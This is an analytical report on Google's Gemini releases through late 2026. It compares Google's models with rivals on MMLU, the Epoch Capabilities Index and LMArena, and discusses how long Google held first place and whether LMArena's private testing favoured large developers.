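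In 2026 Google stopped using previews for its main Flash models and released Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash straight to general availability. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of the cards and their latest revisions, gives 2 September, the model's release date, for 3.8 Flash.

But a stable release no longer lasted as long. Google Cloud had set the retirement date of the revised 1.5 Flash exactly one year after its release. On 8 October, only 56 days after releasing 3.7 Flash, Google began sending requests for it to 3.8 Flash. It also began sending requests for 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash, and in September it had closed the 2.5 models to new users to save computing capacity. When Google released a model straight to "stable", developers didn't have to wait for a finished version, but they had less time before Google replaced it.

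Google released Gemini 4 Argon in nearly the opposite way to 2.5 Pro. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September as "rolling out soon". According to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026), the first outside users were cybersecurity specialists whom Google had vetted through its Fairwind Program. They got the model without its guardrails, the safeguards that make it refuse some requests, probably because people looking for security flaws to fix ask much the same questions as attackers. Google said Argon had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use around the world.

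According to Mills, Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary pre-release process for models and planned to widen access after more testing. Kanchwala (2026) noted in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* that paying developers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan were next in line, but that Google gave no date for a general launch. The general launch came after 13 days, far less than the 64 days Google had held back Gemini Ultra.

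Google published an account of its safety work, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), on 13 October, the day Argon became generally available. The latest revision of Argon's model card has the same date. There may have been an earlier version; if not, only selected partners had used the model before it had a card.

Google also released Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users first, 13 days before everyone else.

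## When was Google ahead, and by which measure?

When Google announced Gemini 1.0 in December 2023, it said that Ultra had beaten OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, including law, biology and history. Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), lists scores of 90.04% for Ultra and 87.29% for GPT-4. Google also called Ultra the first model to reach expert level, because MMLU's creators estimate that human experts score 89.8%. But in a second comparison in the same table, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and Ultra 83.7%.

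The results differ because Google asked the models the questions in different ways. For the lower scores, Google gave each model five sample questions with answers before the real one. For the higher scores, it had the model answer every question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time. If enough of the 32 attempts agreed on an answer, Google used that answer. If not, it used the answer the model rated most likely without any reasoning. Google tuned the required level of agreement separately for each model.

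In an appendix, Google compared this method with two simpler ones:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no written reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| 32 reasoned attempts | 85.0% | about 87% |
| 32 reasoned attempts, or the single answer if they disagree | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Ultra was ahead in only one of the three comparisons, and that one used a method Google had just invented. This doesn't make the result false, since Google tested GPT-4 the same way. But the method involved asking each question 32 times, which few people do with a chatbot, so the simpler comparisons would have been more useful to a customer choosing between the two models.

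Google reported that Gemini Ultra set records on 30 of 32 benchmarks, but some of its leads over GPT-4 were tiny, such as 53.2% to 52.9% on competition maths. GPT-4 was well ahead on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with 95.3% to Ultra's 87.8%. Google found that a hundred extra training steps on web pages related to that test could raise Ultra's score to 96.0%. It left this figure out of the main comparison and acknowledged that benchmark results can depend heavily on the training data.

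Ultra reached the public almost eleven months after GPT-4, so Google seems to have roughly caught up with a model from the previous March.

### Distance from the best rival

Companies choose which test results to advertise, so a combined score is a better guide. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It covers more than 42 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (Jun 2025)*.

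The ECI comes from a statistical model that estimates each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. A plain average would not work because AI models take different sets of tests, and some tests are much harder than others. The further an AI model's capability exceeds a benchmark's difficulty, the higher its expected score, and the estimates are the values that best match the real results. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It also repeats the calculation on 500 resampled versions of the data to get a 90% range for each score.

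The next table compares each Google model with the best rival available at its release, using data as of 1 September 2026. The 90% ranges are in brackets.

| Google model | Released | ECI | Best rival | Rival's ECI | Google's lead | Do the ranges overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L | May 2023 | 114.7 (106.0–127.1) | GPT-4 | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) | −11.5 | Yes |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | December 2023 | 116.9 (110.6–119.7) | GPT-4 | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) | −9.3 | No |
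| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 127.2 (122.6–129.4) | GPT-4o | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) | −1.6 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | February 2025 | 135.6 (132.1–137.3) | o1 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) | −7.0 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 (142.6–147.3) | o1 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) | +2.0 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 (151.3–155.1) | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 (148.9–152.5) | +2.8 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 154.6 (152.5–157.1) | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 (153.7–159.7) | −1.6 | Yes |
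| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 154.4 (152.8–156.4) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | −7.3 | No |

Every rival in the table is from OpenAI. Google had nearly caught up by May 2024, then fell behind again when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Gemini 2.0 Pro was about as good as the best non-reasoning models but trailed o1, a reasoning model. Google had a reasoning model by then, the experimental thinking version of 2.0 Flash, but it scored only 136.2, hardly more than ordinary 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out seven weeks after 2.0 Pro and scored nine points higher.

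Both leads are small compared with the uncertainty. The ranges overlap by about one point in each case, so Google was probably ahead. The overlap for PaLM 2-L means much less, because its range is 21 points wide.

A one-point gap on the index also represents less time than it used to. The best score rose by about 6 points a year among models that did not reason, and has risen by about 14 a year since the first reasoning models were released in September 2024. At those rates, Gemini 1.0 Pro was about a year and a half behind GPT-4, and Gemini 3.5 Flash was about half a year behind GPT-5.5 Pro.

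Some rows are not like-for-like comparisons. The first overstates Google's position, because the public could not yet use the largest version of PaLM 2. The second probably understates it, because Epoch AI has no score for Gemini Ultra, and 1.0 Pro was only the middle size. The last row also compares a small Google model with a large OpenAI one. But Google never released Gemini 3.5 Pro, and 3.1 Pro scored only 0.2 points higher than 3.5 Flash. Google's best score did not rise again until August 2026, when 3.7 Flash reached 157.1, still 5.4 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

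### Two leads of about three weeks

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, 22 days after Google released 2.5 Pro, and took back the lead. It did the same with GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro. That makes 45 days in first place for Google in the three and a half years from GPT-4's release to September 2026. (Epoch AI dates 2.5 Pro to 31 March, which would cut the first lead to 16 days.)

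Google published the model card for 2.5 Pro late, on the day o3 was released, so the model had no card for the whole time it was first.

Other companies' leads usually lasted longer. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 was first for about a year and o1 for a little over three months, until 2.5 Pro overtook it. The lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Each of Google's leads lasted less than half the median.

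Google also never led the index with a stable release in this period, since neither 2.5 Pro nor 3 Pro was stable while it ranked first. The May 2025 preview of 2.5 Pro scored 1.6 points lower than the March version, which is well within the margin of error. The June version, which Google then made stable, scored 145.8, about a point below o3.

### Months in first place on LMArena

Google did much better on LMArena, a public ranking now called Arena. People type in a request, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the one they prefer. A simple win rate would favour models that were paired with weaker ones, so the site uses all the votes to estimate a score for each model. The gap between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other.

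When Google released 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it advertised the model as the leader on LMArena. The June preview gained another 24 points and reached 1,470, according to *Google previews upgraded Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting coding gains*. On 25 June, Google's models were first and second with 1,477 and 1,446 points, and OpenAI's best had 1,428, according to a copy of the ranking in Cherry Studio's *Model Leaderboard* (2025). With a 49-point lead, Google's top model would be expected to win only about 57% of votes against OpenAI's best.

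In mid-October, more than six months after its first release, 2.5 Pro was still tied for first in LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview*, with 1,451 points, alongside two Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It may not have been first the whole time, because GPT-5 joined the ranking on 7 August, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, but by October GPT-5 was in the group just behind.

The length of this run depends partly on how it is counted. Google replaced 2.5 Pro with better-liked versions during those months, so no single model was first throughout. Arena also treats models as tied when their margins of error overlap. In July it adopted a new weighting of votes that widened those margins, and it warned at the time that there would be more ties.

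Gemini 3 Pro joined the ranking on 18 November 2025. Cherry Studio's *Model Rankings* (2026) shows it in third place by 11 February 2026, with 1,486 points, behind two versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that had joined on 6 and 9 February. No older model ranked above it, so it was probably first for about 80 days, compared with 23 on the ECI.

Leaders keep first place on LMArena for about 35 days on average, according to the site's own analysis, as summarised by Aigazine. So Google's leads were unusually long when measured by people's votes, but its leads on benchmark scores were shorter than usual.

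Most benchmarks test whether a model answers a fixed set of questions correctly. On LMArena, voters ask their own questions and pick the answer that seems better, which depends partly on tone, layout and length. The site can correct for some effects of style, but it can't make voters check a difficult proof. Several top models can also answer many everyday requests correctly, and in those cases the votes mostly reflect how pleasant each answer is to read.

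GPT-4.5 shows how much the two measures can differ. In October 2025 it had 1,441 points on LMArena, slightly more than GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. On the ECI it was more than 12 points behind GPT-5, close to a year's progress at the recent rate. Both results can be right, because a model can write answers that people like and still fail at hard maths or programming.

People's preferences also vary with the task. In the same October rankings, 2.5 Pro ranked first for questions about images but tied for fourth at building web pages, with 1,402 points to GPT-5's 1,476.

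The ECI is the better measure of which company had the most capable model, and by that measure Google led only briefly. LMArena is better evidence of which model people enjoyed using, and Google did well on it in 2025.

### Did LMArena favour Google?

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that LMArena's rankings were not fair to everyone. They studied 243 models from 42 developers, using data on about two million contests. They found that LMArena had let a few companies, most notably Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, test several versions of a model privately and withhold the scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

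Private testing helps a company even if all its versions are equally good. Every score includes some luck, so the highest of ten scores will usually overstate how good the model is. A company that can enter only one version doesn't get this advantage.

The big companies also got more data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of all the data from the site and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% combined. On some days, a model from one of the two companies appeared in up to 34% of contests, about ten times the highest rate for the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit developer.

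Developers can use this data to train models for the kinds of requests that voters make. When the researchers increased LMArena data from 0% to 70% of a model's training mix, its win rate on a test built from similar requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows that the data is valuable, but not how much of it Google used.

Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company with its own models in the ranking, so they had a stake in the result. They disclosed this, and said the project began when they noticed that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer contests than its rivals. Most of their figures, though, come from counting contests, which leaves less room for bias than judging quality would.

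In a reply that Willison quoted on his blog, LMArena said that it had designed its policy to prevent companies from simply reporting their best test score, and that it published scores only for models they released. This is only a partial answer, because a company can still choose to release the version that scored best. But LMArena had been at least partly open about the practice. In *The first Chatbot Arena Leaderboard (May 2023)* (2025), it counted more than 300 evaluations of unreleased models and said they benefited its users, who got to try new models early.

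In September 2025 the site began labeling a model's score "preliminary" if it had tested the model anonymously before release. The label stays until enough people have voted on the released model, which makes a lucky test result less useful.

Preferential treatment probably helped Google against small developers, but it does little to explain Google's 49-point lead over OpenAI in June 2025, because OpenAI could also test in private and had received slightly more data. When 2.5 Pro came out, it also ranked first on the ECI, which doesn't depend on LMArena's votes.

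### Gemini 4 in autumn 2026

By November 2026 Google was close to the top again. On 18 November, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked Neon third on the firm's own Intelligence Index, another combined benchmark score. Neon scored 61, one point more than Gemini 4 Carbon and behind only GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Google's best model had ranked tenth in September.

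Google had also been first briefly. Carbon topped the index on 28 October, nine points above Gemini 4 Argon, but only selected users had access to it then. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2, which ranks higher, on 9 November, and Google opened Carbon to everyone the next day. Carbon therefore probably never led the index while the public could use it. Gemini Ultra had much the same problem in 2023, although this time an outside company had tested the model.

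Argon also appeared in a public ranking early. Arena added it on 30 September 2026, before its general release.

Google did better on cost. On Artificial Analysis's separate index for coding agents, Neon scored 59 points, effectively a tie with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, which both scored 58. Neon cost an average of $6.86 per task, compared with $15.47 for Fable 5.2 and $12.61 for Opus 5.5. Anyone could use Neon from the day it came out, so its third place is a fairer measure of Google's position than Carbon's first place.
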